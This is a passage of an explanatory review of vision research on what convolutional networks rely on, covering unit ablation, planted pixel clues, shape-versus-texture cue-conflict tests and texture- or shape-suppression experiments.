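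These results are consistent with the finding that removing a waterfall unit ruins the recognition of waterfalls, because a network that has such a unit may depend on it, while another network learns to recognise waterfalls without one. For edges and curves, we can likewise ask separately whether a particular trained network relies on its detectors and whether any network could do the task as well without them.

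### When ablation misses a unit's role

Suppose two units both reach an activation of 3 at a horizontal edge, and a unit in the next layer detects a bar whenever their sum exceeds 2. Removing either one leaves a sum of 3, so the network still detects the bar. Removing both leaves 0, and the network can no longer detect it. Testing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

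Leavitt and Morcos say this kind of redundancy is one reason ablation studies disagree. In an earlier study they cite, removing single units confirmed that selectivity had little to do with a unit's importance, but removing larger and larger groups of units suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale when they removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given category. Removing the five most important units lowered accuracy on that category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

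Removing groups of units that respond to the same thing can reveal effects like these. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, researchers silenced the face-selective units in every layer of a network. Recognition suffered more for images that activated those units more strongly, with a correlation of magnitude 0.61. Silencing only the face-selective units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the response to faces in the sixth, and the remaining units did not make up for the loss.

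However, a network can compensate during training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network learns not to depend too much on any one unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, ablating single units in that layer did much less damage to the network's recognition of particular categories, but ablating units in the fourth layer did more. Someone who tested only the fifth layer might have concluded that the network no longer depended on specialised units, when it had partly shifted that dependence to the fourth.

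Refitting a model after an ablation changes what the test measures. *Object recognition in primates* describes a model of V1 that distinguished faces from other objects using four groups of units, each tuned to a different fineness of detail. The researchers removed groups and refitted the model. Removing any one group had very little effect, and removing two had a small effect unless they were the two tuned to the finest detail. Because the model was refitted, these small effects show that the remaining groups contained enough information for the task, but the original model may still have used the groups that were removed.

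### Removing orientation-selective units

Ukita (2018) ran the ablation study closest to the question of edges, measuring the orientation selectivity of units in convolutional networks. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that orientation selectivity was correlated with how well networks classified new images, and that ablating highly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos accept this as evidence that some kinds of selectivity matter, and note that the angle of an edge is a much more concrete property than membership of a category.

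Of the two findings, the ablation result is better evidence of reliance, because something else, such as longer training, could both sharpen a network's tuning and improve its accuracy. But a convincing comparison has to match the units in other respects. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones. If early layers also contain more orientation-selective units, a comparison that pools all the layers could produce the same result even if orientation selectivity didn't matter. Zhou and colleagues also found that the size of a unit's weights predicted the loss of accuracy better than any measure of what the unit responded to. The fairest comparison is between units in the same layer with similar weights and average activations but different orientation selectivity.

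A loss of accuracy would not show what the network was using the edges for. Edges occur in both outlines and textures, so losing either kind of information could explain the errors.

Redundancy is also likely to be a problem, because switching off the ten curve units in InceptionV1 would leave the curve features that Gorton found spread over other units. An experimenter could remove those too by subtracting them from the layer's activations, x. For a sparse autoencoder feature with activation f₁ and direction d₁, this gives x − f₁d₁. Comparing the effect with that of subtracting random vectors of the same size would show whether removing curves affects the network more than an arbitrary disturbance does.

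### Planting a feature in the training images

Experimenters can also test which features a network uses without removing anything it has learned. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added a clue to every training image in CIFAR-10, so that the network could learn the categories from either the objects or the clue. They then tested the network with the clue unchanged, replaced with another category's clue, or left out.

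The three tests produce distinctive patterns. Suppose the objects alone allow 90% accuracy and the planted clue is perfectly reliable. With ten categories, networks that relied entirely on one or the other would get these scores:

| What the network relies on | Clue unchanged | Clue swapped | Clue missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The planted clue | 100% | 0% | 10% |

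A network that relies on the clue does worse when the clue is swapped than when it is missing, because a swapped clue always indicates the wrong category, while a network without the clue can still be right by chance.

Malhotra and colleagues tried three kinds of clue. For the first, they turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, with the percentage depending on the category. For the second, they added random values to the pixels. The average value depended on the category, so some categories became slightly brighter overall and others slightly darker. The third clue was a single pixel whose approximate position and colour depended on the category. They had enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels, so this was one pixel among 50,176.

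They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, which had both already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Both networks classified almost every image correctly when the clue was unchanged. When it was removed, their accuracy fell nearly to the 10% expected from guessing, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16 when the clue was a single pixel. Accuracy was at or below 10% when the black and white pixels or the single pixel were swapped. Several standard methods for preventing networks from learning accidental details of their training images made no difference.

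With the second clue, however, both networks did better when the added values were wrong than when there were none, so they depended partly on the presence of the noise. Removing a clue can therefore disrupt a network by making the images unlike those it was trained on. A low score with the clue missing doesn't prove that the network learned nothing about the objects, which is one reason to run the swapped test too.

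A network that uses a perfectly reliable pixel makes fewer errors in training than one that uses the objects. Malhotra and colleagues therefore also trained VGG-16 with the pixel present in only some of the images. When it appeared in 90% of them, accuracy on images without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the original images. As the pixel became rarer, the networks relied on it less and accuracy improved. But accuracy still hadn't fully recovered when 30% of the training images lacked the pixel, so it could do harm even when the networks had plenty of examples without it.

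These experiments show that a network with edge detectors in its first layer may still not use shape when something easier predicts the label, but they don't show whether this happens in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Malhotra and colleagues expect networks to learn shape if it is the most useful feature in the training images. They also argue that popular photo datasets may contain accidental clues similar to the ones they planted, but finding such clues would require studying the photographs themselves.

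### Replacing the first layer with fixed Gabor filters

Malhotra and colleagues then tested whether a first layer more like V1 would make a network less dependent on the planted clues. They replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 Gabor filters that stayed fixed during training. The filters covered eight orientations, four phases and two degrees of elongation. All the filters in a network had the same wavelength, which ranged from 3 to 8 pixels across networks.

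This could work because a long edge filter responds much more strongly to an edge than to a single pixel. The edge filter with (−1, 0, 1) in every row, extended to nine rows, gives a sum of 9 for a vertical edge with full contrast and at most 1 for a single bright pixel on a dark background. A network with a fixed first layer can't learn a filter there that responds strongly to isolated pixels, as an ordinary network can. Later layers could still amplify the pixel's weak signal, so researchers have to test whether they do.

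With wavelengths of about 4 or 5 pixels or more, accuracy was about the same whether the single pixel or the black and white pixels were unchanged, swapped or missing. The added random values still affected accuracy, though less than before, and it stayed well above 10% in all three tests. Results were similar across the range of filter widths that earlier researchers had measured in macaques.

The network with Gabor filters was much less accurate on the original CIFAR-10 images, reaching about 70% compared with about 95% for a standard network. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that ordinary networks get much of their accuracy from fine detail that people ignore. But they had also removed colour from the images and restricted each network to one wavelength, and they acknowledge that both changes may have contributed. People do use colour, and V1 cells respond to many wavelengths,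 so the 25-point drop is a poor estimate of how much ordinary networks rely on features that people don't use.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on orientation. The Gabor filters were 31 by 31 pixels, nearly the size of the 32 by 32 images in this experiment, whereas the filters they replaced were 3 by 3. Large fixed filters with no preferred orientation might also suppress isolated pixels. Converting the images to greyscale weakened the single-pixel clue too, because the pixel's colour no longer helped to identify the category. Training the same network with fixed blurring filters, or with fixed random filters of the same size, would separate the effect of orientation from these other changes.

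Resistance to planted pixels does not mean that the network has switched to shape. Malhotra and colleagues point out that a predictive feature large enough to pass through the Gabor filters would probably mislead the network, as the pixel misled the original one. A patch of stripes in one corner could be such a feature, since Gabor filters respond strongly to stripes. The experiment also provides little evidence about robustness to noise in general, because the noise in these images predicted the category during training. A more common problem is noise that appears only after a network has learned from clean photographs.

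### Comparing networks with people

*Hiding a plane with a pixel* tested only networks. Its comparison with people is based on earlier experiments, in which people preferred shape to other features, and on how hard the planted clues are to see. The single pixel is almost invisible, and people have trouble telling one pattern of noise from another. A person who didn't use such a clue might not have noticed it, rather than having seen it and still relied on shape.

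A fairer test is to train people and networks on the same images, using features that people can easily see, such as a coloured patch. When the same group at the University of Bristol did this, people often ignored predictive features that the networks learned.

One objection is that the people had already learned, from a lifetime of seeing objects, that shape usually matters and a stray patch of colour usually doesn't. They probably wouldn't forget this within an hour. A network trained only on the experimenter's images lacks that earlier experience.

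Malhotra and colleagues addressed part of this objection in two experiments with the single pixel. In the first, they added it to images in three of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and left the other seven categories unchanged. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on the unchanged categories, so it had learned to recognise those from the objects. It did not do the same for the other three, where it was almost perfect with the pixel and worse than chance without it, perhaps because the pixel's absence had become a sign that an image belonged to one of the unchanged categories.

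In the second experiment, VGG-16 first learned all ten categories from unaltered images, reaching nearly 90% accuracy. Malhotra and colleagues then continued its training on images with the pixel. Afterwards, its accuracy was 0% when they swapped the pixel and close to chance when they removed it. The network had lost its ability to recognise the objects, even though the objects had not changed.

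This shows that some relevant experience is not enough to protect a network, but the comparison with people is still uneven. The second round of training could change all the weights that held the earlier learning (catastrophic forgetting), whereas a short experiment doesn't erase a person's ability to recognise horses. Freezing the earlier layers and training only the last one is a better match because it preserves the network's previous learning. Even then, networks trained on ImageNet often rely more on texture than shape, so pre-training on those photographs may not give them the expectation that people bring to the task.

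The objection is a strong argument against claiming that convolutional networks cannot develop a human-like preference for shape, since nobody has trained one on a childhood's worth of visual experience. It gives much weaker support to the claim that existing networks already use features as people do. If people keep naming an object by its shape while a trained network switches to classifying it by a coloured patch, the two rely on different features, whatever the reason.

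## Setting shape against texture in one image

In ordinary photographs, clues such as outline and fur usually match the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested them separately with images whose shape and texture match different labels, including the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier.

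They also tried a simpler test, reducing 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds to black silhouettes or thin edge drawings. The networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. But as with the planted clues, the networks may have done worse partly because the images looked unfamiliar. An image with conflicting clues looks more like a photograph and still contains both shape and texture.

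### Making an image with two possible answers

Style transfer redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. It relies on a convolutional network that has already learned to classify photographs, and it describes texture with a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units in a layer responds at the same positions. The entry for units i and j is

G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm

where F_im is the activation of unit i at position m. Suppose a layer has two units and four positions.

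| Image | Activations of A | Activations of B | A × A | A × B | B × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Same patterns, moved | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Patterns pulled apart | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 18 | 0 | 8 |

The original and the moved version have the same Gram matrix. Pulling the patterns apart changes the matrix because A and B no longer respond together. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together but not where they are, which is roughly the difference between texture and shape.

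To put elephant skin on a cat, the program adjusts the pixels of a new image to reduce two errors at once. The first is the difference between the new image's activations and the cat photograph's at each position, and reducing it preserves the layout. The second is the difference between the new image's Gram matrices and those of a close-up of elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories, such as bear, bottle, clock and truck, with ten object photographs and three texture photographs for each. Bottles have little texture, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept a source photograph only if all four networks they planned to test classified it correctly. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The shape and texture categories matched in 80 of these, leaving 1,200 images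 in which they conflicted.

### Testing people and networks

Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, since the networks have no equivalent of that processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons to show which object they had seen. They had been told that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks received the same images, and a program translated their 1,000 ImageNet labels into the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

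The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a network gives the shape for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture for 600 and something else for 450, its shape bias is 150/750, or 20%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
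| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

This contradicted the popular idea that networks build up whole objects from edges. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks rely mainly on texture.

The researchers also changed the instructions in two control experiments. People told to answer by shape gave almost the same answers as those given neutral instructions. People told to answer by texture still had a substantial shape bias, which the researchers took as a sign that shape is very hard to ignore. In another control, they cut object silhouettes out of texture photographs instead of using style transfer. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the effect depends on how the conflicting images are made.

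### Training on stylised images

The preference for texture could come from the networks' design or from their training photographs. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a different style transfer method from the one used to make the test images. Shape still predicted the label in these pictures, but texture no longer did. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both networks had the same design, so most of the difference must come from the training images.

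The BagNet network helps explain why a network doesn't have to learn shape from ordinary photographs. The receptive fields in its smallest version cover only 9 by 9 pixels, so it can't use the outline of a whole object. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct label was among its top five 70.0% of the time. When it was trained and tested on the stylised photographs, this fell to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

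The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was more robust than the ordinary one to most kinds of noise and distortion, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, down from 76.1%. The researchers combined this robustness with high accuracy by training a network on stylised and ordinary images together and then on ordinary images alone. This network reached 76.7%, which they presented as evidence that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy.

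Later measurements make that explanation doubtful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the final network's shape bias was 23%, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's. Before the last round of training, its shape bias was 37% and its accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary network's. The stylised images may have improved accuracy by adding variety to the training set, but the final network did not become more accurate by preferring shape.

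### What raises or lowers shape bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for causes of this bias in the standard training procedure. Training programs usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A piece from the side of a cat contains plenty of fur but no outline. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

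They then distorted some of the training images in ways that resemble natural variation in what people see. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. The shape and texture columns show how often the network's answer matched each clue, as a percentage of all conflicting images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
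| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The number of shape answers more than tripled, so these networks did become better at using shape. They also became less accurate on ordinary photographs.

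The training objective mattered less. SimCLR learns without labels by matching differently distorted copies of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way, with a final classifier added, had a shape bias of 37.0%. One trained with labels on the same distortions reached 40.4%, so the distortions probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

Changing the network's design had little consistent effect. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions, gave 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching ordinary network. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the correct label. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture.

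Very large networks came closer to the human score. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, the highest recorded in a vision model at the time. The network had learned from about 4 billion images before its final training on ImageNet, so its score reflects the amount and kind of data as well as its size.

Models that combine vision with language also tend to have a higher shape bias than older classifiers. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model. When asked to choose the category that best described each image, the models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. Much of this bias comes from the image network. CLIP's image network, which many of these models use, scores about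 60% without a language model, and adding one changed the score by less than 5 percentage points in most comparisons.

Changing the wording of the prompt also moved the shape bias score, to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the answer matched either the shape or the texture. Prompts that asked for texture were often more effective than prompts that asked for shape. A shape bias score measured with a single prompt therefore depends partly on the wording of that prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues noted that the only models known to match people's score were classifiers built from image generators. The vision-language models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

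In 2026 measurements by Kim and colleagues, ordinary ImageNet networks still varied widely. VGG-16 scored 11%, ResNet-50 22% and InceptionV3 50%. Their AlexNet scored 26%, compared with 43% in the original study and 28% for the version that Hermann and colleagues trained with random crops. A score therefore applies only to the particular trained network tested, not to every network with the same design.

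### How the ratio can mislead

Shape bias does not measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, as Kim and colleagues point out. The first network names neither in the remaining 90% of images.

The score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to identify how far a photograph had been rotated, then trained a classifier on the resulting features. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels in the usual way. Almost all of this difference came from a drop in texture answers, from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

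Damaging a network can also raise its shape bias. Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape bias rose. A higher ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has become more like people.

Reporting the shape and texture percentages alongside the ratio solves this problem. It doesn't solve problems with the images themselves.

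### Mixed clues, unequal visibility and restricted labels

The test relies on style transfer taking the shape from one photograph and only the texture from the other. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing results across categories. If the conflicting images preserve shape, a network should recognise shapes in them from the same categories that it recognises as silhouettes and edge drawings. The results matched those for edge drawings but not those for silhouettes, so style transfer seems to preserve local contours better than whole outlines. Networks' results for the texture categories were also related to their results for the pure shape images, so some shape information must be transferred with the texture. For example, the bottle texture is made of small bottles.

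Style transfer also doesn't make shape and texture equally visible. In one image, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard, and in another, clock texture hides the shape of a bear. Researchers can change how much weight the program gives to each, but no single setting will balance them in every image.

To measure this, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the original images. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often people agree beyond what chance would produce:

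κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between people, measured by kappa, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If people used the 16 categories equally often, chance agreement would be 1/16, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer for a texture only about a third of the time. Because people agree so little on what the texture is, it is hard to say that a network is wrong to prefer it or that a person is right to ignore it.

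De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, raise a more basic doubt about the Gram matrices. They took 5,640 texture photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as striped, blotchy and scaly. For each of 12 convolutional networks, they calculated Gram matrices in five layers and had a program group the photographs into 47 clusters with similar matrices. If the clusters had matched the human categories perfectly, a photograph's cluster would have given about 5.5 bits of information about its category. The best result was about 2.7 bits, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely categories.

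Networks that better predicted brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition did not do better on this measure, although a comparison of 12 networks could miss a weak relationship. The clustering program may also have missed some of the information in the matrices. The study shows that matching Gram matrices is not the same as matching what people mean by a texture, but it doesn't show that stylised elephant skin looks wrong to people. Because the matrices come from a network trained to classify objects, style transfer may present texture in a form that suits such networks better than people.

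The last criticism is that restricting a network to the 16 categories can change its answer. If a network scores "rabbit" highest and "cat" second for an image with a cat's shape, its answer becomes "cat" because "rabbit" is not one of the categories. The network then gets credit for a shape it would not have named. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels, on average only 4% of answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture and 75% matched neither. With restricted labels, an average of 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture.

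The restriction is defensible, because people also had only 16 icons to choose from. It also makes little difference to some networks' shape bias. ResNet-50's was just under 20% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set. But one network trained to resist small adversarial changes scored 90% with all labels and 74% with the restricted set, so a comparison should at least use the same set of labels for every network.

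### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It covers ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. There are 300 source photographs for each. For the shape categories, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture categories, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them, which destroys the outline. People then check the results.

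Each image contains only one of the two clues. Instead of counting correct answers, the test looks at how high the correct label ranks among all of the network's labels:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

If the correct labels for three images rank first, second and hundredth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Simple accuracy would be 33%, because it counts second place and hundredth place equally as errors. A network's shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of its shape and texture sensitivities.

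The new images are much easier to recognise. With no restriction on their labels, convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. People named 99% and 87%, and kappa rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. People may have done better partly because they no longer had to pick out one clue in the presence of another.

The researchers used the new test to compare 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape: using stylised images, distorting textures, matching distorted copies of an image, and mixing or masking training images. On the new test, all four did. On the old one, the eight networks trained on mixed or masked images seemed to rely slightly more on texture than the ordinary network did. On the new test, these eight were more sensitive than the ordinary network to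 both texture and shape, with shape sensitivity of about 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.56.

Adversarial training gave the opposite result. The network that scored 74% on the old test had a shape sensitivity of 0.43 on the new one, below the ordinary network's 0.56, so it had not become better at recognising shapes. Across all the training methods, networks more sensitive to shape tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, as did networks more sensitive to texture.

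The differences between designs were also clearer when the two sensitivities were kept apart.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 50% |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

CMT-B, which combines convolutions with a transformer, is the most sensitive to shape in this table, but InceptionV3 has a much higher shape bias. Among convolutional networks, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. The correlation between receptive field size and shape sensitivity was 0.94. A network that only combines information from small patches can't represent a whole outline, which could explain the correlation, but the networks also differ in other ways. CMT and Swin,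 two transformer designs that first combine nearby details and then cover larger areas, were more sensitive to shape than the plain vision transformers. That comparison involved only two networks of each design.

The new test's main advantage, that no image contains conflicting clues, also limits it. The test measures how well a network recognises each clue alone, not which one determines the answer when both are present. Suppose a network recognises shapes and textures equally well but always follows the texture when they conflict. It would correctly score 0.5 for shape preference on the new test and 0 for shape bias on the old one. ResNet-50, with nearly equal sensitivities to shape and texture and a shape bias of 22%, could be a milder case.

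The choice of categories also matters, because an hourglass may be easier or harder to recognise than a strawberry for reasons unrelated to a general preference for shape. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training comparison with less distinctive categories, none of the four kinds of training had a reliable effect on shape preference. They also judged the new test partly by whether it confirmed their expectations about training, which is a sensible check but would favour the new test even if those expectations were wrong.

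### How much of the original result holds up

The human score of 96% probably overstates how strongly people prefer shape, because the textures were hard for them to recognise. Suppose people recognise 78% of shapes and 42% of textures independently, name whichever one they recognise, and choose at random when they recognise both. They would recognise only the shape in 45% of images, only the texture in 9%, and both in 33%. Their shape bias would be about 71% even with no preference for shape. The two percentages come from different people under different viewing conditions, so this is only an estimate. But the observed 96% is far enough above 71% to suggest that people do prefer shape, as the earlier experiments with children would predict.

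Unequal visibility also weakens the evidence from people who were told to answer by texture. They may have answered by shape because they couldn't identify the texture, rather than because they couldn't ignore the shape.

On the same images, most ordinary ImageNet networks gave many more texture answers than shape answers, while people did the reverse. Restricting the labels did not create this difference, since the convolutional networks also gave more texture answers than shape answers when their responses were unrestricted. But part of what counts as texture in this test is local shape, so it is safer to say that these networks follow local patterns while people follow the overall shape.

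Networks that classify these images by texture can still contain information about shape, whether or not they use it. Hermann and colleagues used the conflicting images to train linear probes on the activations of an AlexNet that preferred texture. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures near the end of the network were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape was harder to decode from the layers that followed.

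A clue that loses when shape and texture conflict may still be important when they agree. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur support the same label, and a network might classify the photograph correctly from either. Burgert and colleagues tested this by suppressing one kind of information at a time, and concluded that ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture.

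## Removing one kind of visual information at a time

A suppression test weakens one kind of information in a photograph, such as its texture, and leaves the rest as intact as possible. The altered photograph still has only one correct label, so the test doesn't force a choice between two clues, as images with conflicting shape and texture do. The score is

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

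A network that labels 90% of the originals and 72% of the altered images correctly has a relative accuracy of 0.80. A lower value means the network relies more on what was removed, provided the alteration removed nothing else. A high value is harder to interpret, because a network that can use either outline or fur will lose little accuracy when only one of them is removed.

### Altering the photographs

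Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used this test to compare people with 12 networks. To remove shape, they cut each photograph into a square grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress global shape, they used a 3 by 3 grid with pieces about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the whole outline but often leaves a wheel or an eye intact. To suppress local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, which has pieces about 37 pixels wide and cuts through these parts as well.

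To remove texture, the researchers used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Neighbours with a very different brightness or colour get little weight, so the filter smooths a surface while blurring its border less than an ordinary average would. Suppose a pixel on dark fur has a brightness of 50, two neighbours on the fur have values of 40 and 60, and a third, just outside the animal's outline, has a value of 200. The ordinary average of the four is 87.5, which blurs the background into the fur. If the filter gives the 200 a weight of 0.05 and the other values a weight of 1, the average is 52.5. To remove colour, the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale.

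They then measured the effects on texture and shape in 800 ImageNet photographs. The two texture measures are how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image is fine detail. The two shape measures are how similar the edges are to those in the original and how well changes in brightness match the original's at each position. A value of 1 means no loss.

| Alteration | Local variation | Fine detail | Edge similarity | Match in brightness changes |
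|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Shuffling, 6 by 6 grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

Each alteration mainly affects what it is meant to affect, and the bilateral filter preserves contours better than ordinary blur. But by these measures, the filter leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling gets perfect texture scores, but the formulas count any value above 1 as 1, so the scores wouldn't show whether the borders between the pieces added fine detail that wasn't in the photograph.

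### Results for people and networks

Twenty people each saw 800 photographs from 16 categories, such as dog, clock and truck. Every photograph had five versions (the original and four altered ones), and each person saw only one version of each photograph. It appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. Participants answered by clicking on a word or choosing "not clear". The experiment used words because Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons in the earlier experiment with conflicting images had encouraged people to answer by shape.

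The networks saw the same images. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a total probability above 0.5.

| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
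| CLIP, vision transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when images were shuffled in the smaller pieces, but only a fifth when the filter smoothed the texture. Shuffling leaves fur and bark largely intact within each piece, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have coped with it. The ResNet-50 did much better with the larger pieces, so it didn't need the whole outline. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment with conflicting images may have made this look like a reliance on texture.

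People also lost the most accuracy when local shape was removed, but they kept about three quarters of it. Of the 12 networks, CLIP came closest to people in every test except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet, a convolutional network, was slightly closer. The plain vision transformer scored 0.636 for local shape, very similar to the ResNet-50 with modern training, so the transformer design alone doesn't explain CLIP's result.

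The size of the gap between people and networks depends on the scoring rule. When Burgert and colleagues took the category with the highest probability as the network's answer, the ordinary ResNet-50's score for local shape rose to 0.361. ConvNeXtV2's rose from 0.647 to 0.748, almost the same as people's. The alterations stayed in the same order from most to least harmful for these networks, so the rule affects the comparison with people more than the conclusion about which information a network needs most.

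When the researchers repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, removing local shape did more harm than removing texture in 88% of them. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which all have distinctive repeated patterns. When they removed two kinds of information at once from several sets of everyday photographs, a ResNet-50 did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

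### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on five sets of medical images and five sets of satellite or aerial images. These sets have different numbers of categories, so they adjusted the score for guessing:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on original images − chance)

With two categories, chance is 50%, so a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% scores (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.50. The simple ratio, 70/90, would be 0.78.

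| Images | What the networks relied on |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Mostly local shape; texture and colour mattered less |
| Medical images | Colour in most sets, with large differences between sets |
| Satellite and aerial images | Texture and colour more than in photographs, local shape less |

The medical results depend on what the images show. Smoothing texture moderately harmed the classification of tissue samples and blood cells, but harmed that of retinas and skin marks very little. Chest X-rays have no colour to remove. In satellite images, repeated patterns largely define categories such as farmland and residential areas, so a network that did not use texture would miss much of what distinguishes them.

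The networks all had the same design, so the differences must come from the images, the labels and the details of training. Some networks were not very good at their tasks, which makes their reliance on particular features less informative. The one trained on retinal images averaged only 44% across its categories. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet made satellite classifiers somewhat more sensitive to the loss of shape and less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour.

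### Does shuffling only remove shape?

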